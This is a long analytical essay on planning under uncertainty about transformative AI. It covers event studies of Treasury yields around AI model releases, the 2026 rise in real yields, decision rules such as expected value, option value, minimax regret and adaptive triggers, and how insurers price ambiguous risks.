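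Taken literally, the results mean that investors responded to better AI by expecting slower growth or by thinking an extreme outcome, good or bad, was less likely. Over all 30 releases, the effects add up to a drop of 1.47 percentage points in expected annual growth, or 2.93 points in the annual chance of an extreme outcome. Both are hard to believe. The first would eliminate most of an ordinary 2% growth rate. The second requires investors to have started with an annual chance of at least 2.93%, or about 45% over 20 years, unless news between releases kept pushing their estimates back up.

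Bond prices also provide direct evidence that a lower chance of extreme outcomes can't be the whole explanation. If only that chance had changed, the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds of the same maturity would have risen by the same percentage. At long maturities, ordinary bonds gained more, perhaps because investors came to expect lower inflation, but the difference is only marginally significant.

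Andrews and Farboodi accept that these magnitudes are surprisingly large and that the model's assumptions are implausible, so they treat the model as one of several possible interpretations. Its most questionable assumption is that people can insure each other against every risk, which allows everyone to be modeled as a single average consumer. The main alternatives drop either this assumption or the assumption that Treasuries are safe.

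Maresca's explanation is that AI could leave people who hold safe bonds poorer even as the economy grows, so they save more. The economist Ricardo Caballero offers an explanation that doesn't require anyone to expect to become poorer. In his account, AI gains go mostly to wealthy households, which save a larger share of what they have, and yields fall because some of those savings go into bonds. Share prices should normally rise too, since wealthy households would gain largely through shares. The lack of a clear pattern in share prices therefore counts against Caballero's explanation, but not strongly, because they fluctuate so much.

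The economists Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron think Treasury yields fell around good AI news because US government debt became safer. If AI makes the economy grow faster, tax revenue rises and the government becomes more likely to repay its debts in full, so investors accept a lower yield. Insurance against a US default should then become cheaper when good AI news arrives. Andrews and Farboodi looked at five-year contracts of this kind, known as credit default swaps, and found little change. Corporate bond yields also fell around good news. If only the government had become safer, the gap between corporate and Treasury yields should have widened, but it didn't.

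These checks weaken the government-debt explanation but don't rule it out. A five-year contract is weak evidence of whether the government will be solvent in 2050, and AI might make companies safer too. The US could also reduce the real value of its debt through inflation without triggering default insurance. But yields also fell on inflation-linked bonds, which protect their holders against that.

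Better evidence could separate the three explanations. If Maresca is right, bondholders should expect to consume less after good AI news, which surveys could measure. If Caballero is right, wealthy households should be buying safe bonds of all kinds, including those of governments with little debt. If Kung and colleagues are right, yields should fall most in heavily indebted countries that expect AI to increase their tax revenue.

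None of these explanations accounts for why bad news didn't raise yields. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even the disappointing releases were mildly encouraging. On another Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI by 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 points around the 13 "bad" releases and 1.3 points around the 17 good ones. But the probability had passed 95% by autumn 2023, so the comparison mostly reflects releases from 2022 and 2023.

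### Open and closed models

All the models in the main sample are closed, meaning only the company that made them can run or modify them freely. Anyone can download and adapt an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) compared 24 closed releases with 23 open-weight ones. Over the 15 trading days before and after each release, long-term yields fell by about 0.1 points for closed models and rose by about the same amount for open-weight ones. The net effect across all 47 releases was roughly zero.

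This would solve the problem of the implausibly large totals, because beliefs need not have drifted in one direction for three years. It also provides some evidence about the rival explanations. If closed models mainly enrich a few companies and their shareholders while open ones spread the gains, both Maresca and Caballero could explain why yields fall around closed releases but not open ones. The government-debt explanation fits less well, since cheap open models should also help growth and tax revenue. Björkegren mentions the possibility that open models lead many ordinary firms to borrow so they can train and run their own systems, which would push rates up.

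But Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later. Andrews and Farboodi used the same Metaculus question, so the difference they found between good and bad news may depend on which releases they included. When they added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around good news, but the result was less statistically significant.

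The rise around open releases is also less certain than the fall around closed ones. In some of Björkegren's tests, the rise was hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields. Together, the two studies make it likely that long-term yields change around the time closed models are released, but they don't establish what investors believe about AI.

### Real yields rose in 2026

Other forces moved yields more than AI releases did. The 30-year real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to an average of 2.58% in December 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). The 30 releases over nearly the same period should have pushed it down.

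After dipping to an average of 2.52% in February 2026, the yield climbed again and reached 3.02% on 20 August. Kotok's *The Scott Bessent Trade* (2026) says investors had not seen that level in 25 years. An auction of 30-year inflation-linked bonds around the same time cleared slightly lower, at 2.973%, according to 东方财富网's Chinese-language report *美国财政部拍卖80亿美元30年期通胀保值国债（TIPS） 得标利率2.973% 投标倍数2.82* (2026). By 24 September the yield was about 2.95%, Kotok wrote in a second edition of the article.

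The yield on ordinary 30-year bonds followed a similar path. It peaked at 5.66% on 5 October and was 5.43% on 15 October, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.427%* (2026). The yield had dropped to 5.23% by 25 November.

On 3 December, the ten-year real yield was 2.95% and the ordinary ten-year yield was 5.08% (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). An auction of ten-year inflation-linked bonds in September had cleared at 2.653%, already the highest result since 2008 (杨, *美国10年期通胀保值国债中标收益率创2008年危机来最高，需求不及预期*). In August, Kotok calculated that prices implied average inflation of 2.24% over the following 30 years. Subtracting that from the 5.23% yield on 30-year bonds on 25 November gives a real yield of roughly 3.0%. Ten-year yields rose over the following week, so the 30-year real yield was probably at or slightly above 3% at the start of December.

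*Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) compares ordinary and inflation-linked ten-year yields from 27 February to late September and finds that most of the rise was in the real yield rather than in compensation for inflation. The four main possible explanations for higher real rates are central bank policy, government deficits, borrowing by AI companies and faster expected growth.

### Central banks, deficits or AI?

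The maturities at which yields rose most may hint at why yields rose. The figures below come from Morningstar's *2-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.633%*, *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.845%* and *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.234%* (all 2026).

| Maturity | 27 February 2026 | Autumn high | 25 November 2026 | Change since start of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.38% | 4.92% | 4.63% | +1.2 points |
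| 10 years | 3.96% | 5.31% | 4.85% | +0.7 points |
| 30 years | 4.63% | 5.66% | 5.23% | +0.4 points |

Two-year yields, which mostly reflect what investors expect the Federal Reserve to do, rose three times as much as 30-year yields. Consumer prices in October were 4.1% higher than a year earlier. At the start of December, investors had fully priced in a quarter-point Fed rate rise on 9 December, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026). The two-year yield was back up to 4.86% by 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

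By a rough calculation, the Fed can explain only part of the rise. Suppose investors have raised their forecast of short-term rates by 1.2 points for the next three years and left it unchanged after that. The average expected rate would then rise by about 0.4 points over ten years and about 0.1 over 30 years. That would explain around half of the rise in ten-year yields and perhaps a third of the rise in 30-year yields, leaving about 0.3 points unexplained at each maturity.

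Government deficits could explain the rest. The more a government borrows, the higher the yield it may have to offer to attract lenders and compensate them for the risk that it won't repay in full. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, argues that this is the main reason for high long-term yields. AI companies are also borrowing heavily, but according to Brooks, the corporate sector is far less short of savings than it was in the technology bubble of the early 2000s. Public borrowing is large by historical standards. Britain's 30-year yield also reached 5.82% in September, its highest since 1998, according to a headline on the site that published 杨's article. That is consistent with a deficit problem shared by several rich countries, but AI borrowing in the US could also raise rates abroad because lenders can move money between countries.

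Brooks tested the two explanations using the fall in AI shares in early November, when investors worried that the midterm election results would lead to tighter rules on data centres. Brooks reasoned that if the AI build-out had pushed long-term yields up, they should have fallen when its prospects got worse. Two-year and ten-year yields did fall that week, but the rate for ten-year lending starting ten years from now, which is less sensitive to current Fed policy, did not.

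Brooks also looked at how bonds reacted to that week's jobs report. Employers had added 165,000 jobs, against a forecast of 70,000, and the two-year yield rose by 0.05 points. Brooks argues that the reaction would have been weaker than usual if investors believed US growth depended on AI.

The test is clever, but one week is very little evidence. The elections could have changed expectations about taxes and spending as well as data centres, and a few days of falling share prices don't cancel loans AI companies have already taken out. Yields also swung so sharply over the next two weeks that any effect of the AI sell-off would be hard to detect. The 30-year yield rose by 0.22 points to 5.48% in the week to 13 November, its largest weekly rise since April 2025, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Rises to 5.480% This Week* (2026). It then fell for eight trading days in a row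 and ended up lower than before the rise.

Brooks's result also doesn't show that AI is irrelevant to deficits. If Kung, Lustig and Paron are right, investors are counting on AI growth to make the US debt affordable. A loss of confidence in AI would then raise long-term yields, which could offset any fall caused by less borrowing for data centres. This could explain why the distant rate barely moved.

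Borrowing by AI companies probably raises yields somewhat, but the earlier finding that weaker housing investment has offset much of the data-centre boom suggests that the effect is still modest. Higher expected growth is even harder to establish. Andrews and Farboodi cite work by Jessica and Jonathan Wachter (2026), who infer from technology companies' spending and industry forecasts that GDP growth could be high, with a lot of uncertainty. This evidence may reflect what the companies building AI expect, and bond investors may well disagree. If the pattern of 2022–25 had continued, 2026's rapid AI progress would have lowered yields. Repeating the event study with the 2026 releases would show whether that pattern has broken down or other forces outweighed it.

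Expected Fed policy is the best-supported explanation for the rise in yields at short maturities. Deficits are the most plausible explanation for the part of the rise at long maturities that Fed policy doesn't explain, though the case for them still rests partly on ruling out other causes. The data can be explained without assuming that investors changed their minds about transformative AI in 2026.

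### What a planner can infer about timelines

The 30-year real yield rose by about 0.4 points from December 2025 to early December 2026. If the whole rise came from investors increasingly expecting a payment in 30 years to be worthless, they would have raised their estimate of that chance by about 12 percentage points starting from zero, or by less if they already saw some risk. That would be a large change of opinion, but ordinary causes can explain the whole rise, so we can't tell from yields whether opinion changed that much or not at all. Opinion might have changed by more if fear of displacement pushed yields down while other forces pushed them up.

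It is also unclear whether rising or falling yields would signal AI progress. A planner who follows Chow and colleagues would interpret rising real yields as a sign that investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction, while one who relies on the pattern Andrews and Farboodi found would treat falling yields as the sign of AI progress. Because neither relationship is firmly established, a rise or fall in yields should hardly change anyone's timeline.

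Some investors buy long-term bonds without betting on what the future holds. In September, the US Treasury tried to buy back up to $6 billion of its long-term debt but received too few offers. Kotok suspects that many holders had bought the bonds to match payments they must make decades from now, and did not want to give them up. Such holders would keep their bonds regardless of when they expected transformative AI.

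The event studies suggest that long-term bonds react to at least some AI news, so investors probably don't regard AI as just another profitable product. That is weak evidence against a plan that gives transformative AI no weight. It doesn't help a planner choose among the Metaculus median of 2033, Erdil's 2040 and the expert panel's 2050.

Current yields are still useful as prices, whatever caused them to rise. At the real yield available at the end of 2022, securing $100 of purchasing power 30 years later cost about $62. At 3%, it costs about $41. The higher yield makes it cheaper to save for a distant expense and reduces the present value of pension promises. But some of the outcomes AI forecasters worry about would prevent the government from paying bondholders, or make the money useless by the time it did.

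## When does an uncertain forecast justify changing a plan?

Planners cannot determine from bond yields or forecasters' predictions when transformative AI will arrive. They can often make a good decision anyway, because a scenario should influence a plan only to the extent that changing the plan would change the outcome in that scenario.

Suppose a company can pay an extra $3 million for a lease that it can cancel early. It sees a 70% chance of modest change, in which it never cancels and simply loses the $3 million. It sees a 10% chance of a boom that displaces labour, in which cancelling leaves it $50 million better off after the fee. The remaining 20% is a catastrophe that would leave the owners with nothing under either lease. The expected gain from the flexible lease, in millions of dollars, is:

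0.7 × (−3) + 0.1 × 50 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.9

Displacement is unlikely, but the choice of lease depends on it and not on catastrophe, which is twice as likely. The flexible lease would still be slightly better if the chance of displacement were only 5% and the chance of modest change were 75%.

An assessment of a plan's outcome has to include the years before the scenario arrives. A catastrophe in 2045 would make a saver's balance in 2046 irrelevant, but the saver would still have given up spending in the 2030s. The same catastrophe can therefore matter for a savings plan but not for a lease.

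### Expected value

The lease calculation compares actions by expected value, which is the sum of an action's results in each scenario, each multiplied by that scenario's probability. The planner chooses the action with the highest expected value. This works well when the planner can give at least rough probabilities and could survive the worst result. If a loss could ruin the planner, dollars are the wrong unit for measuring results, because losing its last $10,000 hurts a household much more than gaining another $10,000 helps it.

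Forecasters should usually spread their probabilities over many years. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that when well-informed people keep disagreeing, nobody should be confident in a narrow range of dates. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three to 100 years away.

Even a fairly high chance that transformative AI arrives early may not change which action is best. Ord puts the chance of it arriving within five years at about one in five. A project that takes five years to produce results, and would be useless if transformative AI came first, therefore keeps about 80% of its expected value. It is still better than a project that is half as good but produces results immediately. If the chance were 50%, the two would be equal. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it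 will remain the best about half the time once they account for AI timelines.

Expected value can mislead if the planner compares acting now only with never acting. Often the planner can also decide later.

### Waiting for information

Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose a project costs 100. It will be worth 150 if demand appears, which has a probability of 0.6, and 40 otherwise. Building now gains 0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × 40 − 100 = 6 on average, so the project looks worthwhile.

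Suppose the planner can wait a year, see whether demand appears, and build only if it does. That gives a 60% chance of gaining 50, or 30 on average. At a 5% discount rate, 30 next year is worth about 28.6 today, so waiting is worth about 22.6 more than building now.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, showed that making an irreversible investment now is justified only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the investment will turn out to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. In the example, there is a 40% chance of losing 60, so waiting avoids an expected loss of 24. Waiting also delays the expected gain of 30 by a year, but that costs only 1.4.

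Delay can have other drawbacks, and the table shows how large each would have to be, on its own, to make building now as good as waiting.

| Cost of waiting a year | Break-even level |
|---|---|
| Income the project would have earned during that year | 22.6 |
| Higher construction cost | 139.5 instead of 100 |
| Chance that the opportunity disappears | 79% |

These thresholds are high. Building immediately would make sense only if a year's delay meant losing income equal to almost a quarter of the construction cost.

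Raising the payoff of the good outcome doesn't strengthen the case for building now much either. If the project were worth 300 instead of 150 when demand appears, building now would gain 96 on average, but waiting would still gain more, at 114.3. Bernanke explains that waiting is valuable only because it avoids mistakes, so good news matters only if it increases the loss from waiting.

The standard advice to invest whenever the expected return exceeds the cost omits the value of being able to wait. The economist Pindyck describes an irreversible investment as "killing" the option to invest later, and the value of that lost option is a real cost. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, modelled a project whose costs and benefits keep fluctuating and found that, under reasonable assumptions, it is best to wait until the benefits are twice the costs. Majd and Pindyck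 (1987), in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, showed that the standard rule can also lead to gross over-investment in projects that take a long time to build.

Some firms seem to behave this way. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* found that the theory explained well both when Canadian copper mines added capacity and how much they added, while the data rejected the standard rule. But copper prices move every day, so a mine owner who waits is sure to learn something. It is much less clear that a planner waiting for news about transformative AI will learn anything.

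The worked example assumes that the planner will know demand after one year. Suppose instead that demand might still be unclear by then, in which case the planner builds anyway. If the delay also costs 10 in lost income, waiting is worthwhile only if there is at least a 45% chance that demand will be clear after a year. Bernanke notes that uncertainty is no reason to wait if it won't shrink soon. In Forethought's essay, Ord thinks uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive is very unlikely to go away until the technology is almost here.

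Waiting until the experts agree is usually a bad plan. Waiting makes sense when a specific piece of information will arrive by a known date, would change the decision, and is worth more than what is lost by the delay. Waiting to see whether tenants renew their leases next year, for example, may meet these conditions.

Sometimes a planner can learn only by acting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares three choices for a firm considering an AI system: install it fully, run a pilot, or wait. A pilot earns nothing immediately, but the firm learns skills it can use if it installs a system later. Running a pilot is better than waiting when the expected value of those skills exceeds the pilot's cost.

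In one of Tewari's examples, AI capability is expected to rise from 1 to 1.8, and full installation costs 2. If the installed system can absorb only 20% of the improvement, installing now is worth −0.10, waiting 0.01 and a pilot 0.12. If it can absorb 80%, installing now is worth 0.36 and becomes the best choice. Expecting AI to improve faster can therefore be a reason to delay, since today's system would be obsolete sooner, but that reason is much weaker if the system is easy to upgrade.

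Tewari works at a firm that invests in AI, and chose the numbers for illustration. The model also assumes that the firm knows in advance how much it will learn from a pilot. The comparison is still useful for plans that don't involve installing AI, because people choosing between committing and waiting often overlook a cheap first step.

### Minimising regret

An action's regret in a scenario is how much less it yields than the best available action would have. The minimax regret rule, which doesn't use probabilities, selects the action whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest.

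A hypothetical city council owns a site and can fill it with offices, build half the offices and keep the remaining land, or build nothing. The gains below are invented and given in millions of dollars, with regrets in brackets. In a catastrophe, the council's money is worthless whichever option it chooses.

| Scenario | Build everything | Build half | Build nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change | 30 (0) | 20 (10) | 0 (30) |
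| Broad boom | 50 (0) | 35 (15) | 0 (50) |
| Boom that displaces labour | −70 (70) | −30 (30) | 0 (0) |
| Catastrophe | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Investment bust | −20 (20) | −5 (5) | 0 (0) |
| Largest regret | 70 | 30 | 50 |

Building half has the smallest maximum regret. Any of the three actions may have the highest expected value, depending on the probabilities. The first column lists the probabilities in the same order as the scenarios above.

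| Probabilities | Build everything | Build half | Build nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 15%, 5%, 5%, 15% | **19.0** | 15.0 | 0 |
| 35%, 15%, 20%, 10%, 20% | 0 | **5.3** | 0 |
| 15%, 10%, 50%, 10%, 15% | −28.5 | −9.3 | **0** |

The council doesn't need a precise forecast to choose. If the probability of displacement rises from its value in the first row and the other probabilities shrink in proportion, building everything is best until displacement reaches about 14%, building half is best from there to about 37%, and building nothing is best above that. Two councillors who put the chance of displacement at 18% and 35% should therefore both vote to build half. Raising the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 50% in the same way doesn't change the ranking of the options.

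Because the regret method ignores probabilities, it selects building half even if displacement has a one in a million chance. Adding another option can also change the method's choice among the original ones. Suppose the council could trade the site for a stake in a data centre that gains 60 in the displacement scenario and 10 in a broad boom, but loses 30 under modest change and 70 in a bust. The stake's largest regret is 70, but adding it as an option raises the regret of every other action under displacement, to 130 for building everything, 90 for building half and 60 for building nothing. The method now selects building nothing instead of building half, even though it does not select the stake.

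In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, Ord lists minimising regret among the common mistakes in planning around AI. People imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of work obsolete, but that feeling doesn't show that the work was a bad bet. This is a fair criticism of using regret as the only criterion. A regret table is still helpful when people roughly agree on what would happen in each scenario but not on the probabilities, because it shows what each action puts at risk. They should then check how far the choice depends on the probabilities.

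### Adaptive planning

An adaptive plan states in advance which observations will trigger which changes. Researchers developed methods for making such plans for problems like climate change, which involve "deep uncertainty." *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* defines this as a situation in which the parties to a decision don't know or can't agree on how the system works, how likely its different inputs are, or which outcomes matter most. Transformative AI involves deep uncertainty because people don't know or can't agree on any of these three things.

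In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes ask which actions today would serve long-term interests across many possible futures, rather than what the long-term future will bring. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes how computers can test a strategy against a very large number of futures to find the ones that matter for policy. The council could run a small version of this test by starting with the proposal to build everything and looking for the conditions under which it fails. The proposal fails if the probability of displacement is above about 14%, so the council would watch that probability.

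*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013) turns this into a sequence of decisions. Planners commit to some short-term actions and set up a framework to guide later ones. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, add that every policy can reach a tipping point at which it no longer meets its objective. Planners map out which actions could replace it and which signals should prompt the switch, as in the Thames flood plan for London's defences. The change can also be automatic. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, give the example of a safety valve in climate policy that ensures emissions fall while limiting the cost.

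Adaptive planning suits long commitments that a planner can divide into stages, as long as the signals come early enough to act on. It works poorly if the whole commitment has to happen at once, or if AI development moves as fast as Kokotajlo expects, with a decade of progress in months. In that fast case, there might be no time to respond between the signal and the effect, so a planner worried about it has to buy protection beforehand, as with the cancellable lease.

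### Writing a trigger

"If AI starts to threaten office jobs, the council will review its plans" is a weak trigger because it doesn't specify a measurement, a deadline or an action. Someone can always argue that the moment hasn't come.

A usable trigger needs a number that someone outside the organisation publishes regularly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the research organisation RAND, suggests rethinking long timelines when AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own or substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. Outsiders could test the software threshold, but the research threshold is weaker because AI companies hold most of the data and people could argue for months about what "substantially" means.

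The number that triggers a change should also be relevant to the plan. In April 2026, the RAND report listed FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, among the tests on which AI remained well below expert level. By September, AI could solve nearly all of the problems. A council that had used FrontierMath as its trigger would have had to reconsider its plan for offices within months, without learning anything about demand for them.

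Signals that bear more directly on a plan tend to come later. If the council needs a year to decide and two years to convert offices into flats, it needs about three years' warning before tenants leave. Falling rents might give only one year's. The council can deal with this by setting two triggers, so that an early, unreliable signal leads to a cheap step, such as drawing up conversion plans, and a later, more reliable signal leads to the expensive one.

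The council can calculate whether an unreliable signal is worth acting on. Suppose it thinks displacement has a 10% chance, and that a certain fall in hiring for office jobs would appear in 80% of the futures that lead to displacement and 20% of the others. If the fall appears, the chance of displacement rises to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%, which is above 14%, so the council should build only half. If hiring holds up, the chance drops below 3% and building everything remains the best choice. A signal that could never move the probability past 14% wouldn't be worth using as a trigger.

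The hardest part is making an institution act once the trigger fires. The RAND report warns against automatic tripwires, pointing out that AI has passed professional exams and beaten one benchmark after another without any single milestone causing a large change in policy. People dispute what each milestone means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. That is a good reason not to tie a drastic, irreversible action to a single number. It is a weaker reason against triggers that change the default. The council could write:

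*If office vacancies in the official city survey exceed 20% for two quarters in a row, work on the second half stops within 60 days. It resumes only if two-thirds of councillors vote for a written explanation of why the figure is misleading.*

Councillors can still overrule the trigger if the survey is wrong, but the people who want to carry on now have to make their case. The trigger works best if the council agrees on it before anyone's job or reputation depends on the second half. Tewari similarly recommends deciding at the start of a pilot what would lead to full adoption and what would end it, because pilots can otherwise become a recurring expense.

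### The case for ignoring the forecasts

Many planners respond to expert disagreement by carrying on as before, and the record of past forecasts gives some support for doing so. In 2015, Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 predictions about AI timelines and, according to the RAND report, could not distinguish the experts' forecasts from those of non-experts or from earlier forecasts that had failed. Forecasting methods have improved since then, and recent forecasts have mostly underestimated progress, but nobody has a track record of predicting transformative AI itself.

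However, carrying on as before also relies on a forecast, which is that nothing transformative will happen during the life of the plan. Given the disagreement among experts, that is a confident prediction. In the interview, Ord compares the situation to a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and it should also start on earthworks to divert the lava in case it has time to finish them. Disagreement is a good reason to reject a plan that works only if transformative AI arrives on one particular date or never arrives.

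A more practical problem is that forecasts can reverse. Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026, and an institution that followed each update would have paid to change course twice. Changing a plan is an investment that may be hard to undo, so the value of keeping options open can be a reason to stick with the old plan.

Changing a plan should require more evidence when switching is expensive. Suppose it costs the council $5 million to redesign the project in either direction. If it has planned to build everything, it should switch to half only when the chance of displacement exceeds about 24%, instead of 14%. If it has planned to build half, it should go back to building everything only when the chance falls below about 3%. Between those levels, it should keep whichever plan it has. Most updates to AI timelines would then require no action, but a large enough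 one still would.

The most philosophical objection is that small probabilities of enormous losses can dominate every decision. Ord says in the interview that even a 1% chance of human extinction means about 80 million expected deaths. If a pension board included that figure in its calculations, investment returns and contribution rates would barely affect its decisions.

Most planners don't face this problem, because their plans don't affect the risk of extinction. The pension board can't change that risk by choosing a different contribution rate, so the 80 million deaths are the same for every option and don't affect the choice. A government that regulates AI companies may be able to change the risk. Before multiplying by 80 million or more, it should want evidence that a proposed measure would reduce the risk, and by roughly how much. That rules out many bad arguments, but it doesn't settle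 how much a government should spend on a tiny reduction in a risk that large when nobody can measure the reduction.

### The case for acting early

Some commitments can't be undone. If a council borrows for 30 years to build offices and demand vanishes after ten, it still has to repay the loan. Before signing, it could have planned a smaller building, chosen a design that is easy to convert or negotiated the right to stop halfway. Such choices may be cheap before signing but impossible afterwards, so even a modest chance of a structural break can justify them.

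Not committing can also be irreversible. The council may lose the site, its planning permission or a good interest rate, and the city may turn out to need the offices. So irreversibility is a reason to choose whichever action keeps the more valuable choices open at a reasonable price, which isn't always delay. In the lease example, the right to cancel was worth buying at $3 million. At a fee of $8 million, with the gain under displacement reduced to $45 million, the company would lose $1.1 million on average by buying it.

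Preparation can also take longer than the warning allows. The RAND report suggests that policies for workers should mostly respond to effects that governments can observe, such as lost jobs and falling wages. But it can take years to legislate and set up better unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs. A government that waited for mass displacement before starting would leave people without help when they most needed it. These systems cost money and may never be needed on that scale, which is a good reason not to pay out large benefits in advance, but a much weaker reason not to write the rules and test the payment system.

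Advocates of early action often add that being unprepared does far more harm than preparing too much. That may well be true for some dangers, but the RAND report notes that the argument can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. The losses from preparing too much are also easy to miss. If a council leaves a site empty for 20 years because it fears displacement, nobody can name the businesses that would have opened there. In the regret table, that mistake costs $30 million under modest change and $50 million in a broad boom. The council should take those losses as seriously as the $70 million it would lose by building everything before a displacement boom.

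## What do insurers do about risks they cannot price?

Insurers often sell protection against events whose probability they don't know, such as the failure of a new type of satellite or a leak from an old fuel tank. They can do this partly because an ordinary property or liability policy lasts only a year. An insurer that has charged too little can raise the price at the next renewal or stop offering the policy. Few long-term planners can do the same, but some of insurers' other methods may be easier for them to use.

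Insurers can exclude a cause of loss from a policy, leaving the customer to bear it. They can also cap the payout, which helps when nobody knows how large a loss could get, or charge extra because the probability is uncertain. Reinsurance passes part of the risk to another insurer, which might agree to pay the part of a hurricane's losses between $50 million and $200 million. When reinsurers refuse a risk, ordinary insurers are likely to drop it too, according to *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993). The last resort is a government backstop, in which the state guarantees or organises payment for losses too large for private insurers.

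### Why ambiguity costs money

Ambiguity is uncertainty about probabilities. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies that each pay $100,000 for a claim. If each customer independently has a known 1% chance of claiming in a year, the insurer expects 10 claims that year, with a standard deviation of 3.1.

Now suppose the rate is the same for all customers but is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%. The insurer still expects 10 claims. Chance contributes 9.9 to the variance, and not knowing the rate adds 1,000² × 0.005² = 25, so the standard deviation is the square root of 34.9, or 5.9. Selling more policies reduces the variation due to chance, relative to the expected number of claims, but not the variation due to the unknown rate.

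| Policies | Expected claims | Standard deviation, known rate | Standard deviation, unknown rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9.9 | 51 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 31 | 501 |

An insurer with 100,000 policies that wants to be 99% sure of paying every claim needs enough money for about 1,070 claims if it knows the claim rate and about 1,580 if it doesn't. The difference is roughly $51 million, or $510 per policy. If shareholders want an extra 10% a year for putting that money at risk, not knowing the rate adds about $51 to the price of a policy with $1,000 in expected claims.

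### What actuaries and underwriters charge

Actuaries, who calculate premiums, ask for much more than an extra 5%. Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, asked 469 of them to price a one-year warranty on a computer part that would cost $100 to repair. Some read that experts agreed on the chance of failure, while others read that experts disagreed and received the same number as a best estimate. In some versions the computers would fail independently, and in others they would all fail together. The table shows the average results, converted to prices per dollar of expected loss.

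| How the computers fail | Experts agree | Experts disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | $1.18 | $1.79 |
| All together | $1.67 | $2.78 |

The arithmetic above doesn't easily explain the bottom row. If all the computers fail together, the insurer faces a single gamble, and a disputed 10% chance of losing everything is no different from an agreed one. Yet the actuaries charged two-thirds more when experts disagreed. Six refused to insure at all, and five of them had been given the disputed risk of all the computers failing together.

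Some actuaries left notes suggesting they used rules of thumb. One calculated an expected loss of $1,000, multiplied it by 100/70 and rounded the result up to $1,450. Insurers have a better reason for caution when several bid for the same business. The one that most underestimates the risk tends to win, so each has reason to add a margin if their estimates vary widely.

Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (2011), asking 80 people at US insurers, most of them actuaries, to price cover for 1,000 homes, each facing a possible $100,000 loss from fire, flood or hurricane. Two modelling firms either agreed on a 1% annual probability, agreed on a range of 0.5% to 2%, or disagreed, with one firm estimating 0.5% and the other 2%. The average premium was $1,281 for the known probability, $1,596 for the range and $1,668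 for the disagreement, so ambiguity appears to raise prices by 25% to 30%.

That comparison overstates the effect because the midpoint of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, which makes the expected loss $1,250 instead of $1,000. Measured against expected loss, the markup was 28% for both the known probability and the range, and 33% for the disagreement. Cabantous and colleagues also ran a test designed to allow for this, but subtracted $1,125 instead of $1,250. The median premiums of $1,000, $1,500 and $1,925 still suggest some aversion to ambiguity. The warranty experiment is better evidence because its best estimate was the same whether or not the experts agreed.

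The same 80 people also quoted an annual price for a 20-year contract. On average they asked for $1,307 when the probability was known and $1,582 when there was an agreed range for it, almost the same as for a one-year contract. They therefore charged almost nothing extra for giving up 19 chances to change the price. They had nothing at stake in a questionnaire, but an insurer that priced this way would be making an expensive mistake if the probability were likely to change.

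Customers may pay for the same ambiguity several times. Surveys of underwriters, who decide whether to offer a policy and at what price, show the same aversion to ambiguity. Kunreuther and colleagues explain that an underwriter may add a margin for ambiguity without realising that the actuary has already added one, and the reinsurer may charge for it too.

### When the state steps in

The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers more than $30 billion. Most had not charged separately for terrorism because they thought the risk too small to matter. Reinsurers stopped covering terrorism within months, and most states let ordinary insurers exclude it from business policies. Some lenders then hesitated to finance large buildings because the owners could no longer insure them against an attack.

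Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002. It requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses and commits the government to sharing very large losses. Under the current terms, an insurer pays its losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines of insurance, and the government pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion in such premiums and $700 million in losses would pay $300 million, and the government $400 million. The scheme applies only if the industry's losses exceed $200 million, and it doesn't cover losses above $100 billion a year. Congress intended it to last three years, but in 2019 extended it for the fourth time, to the end of 2027.

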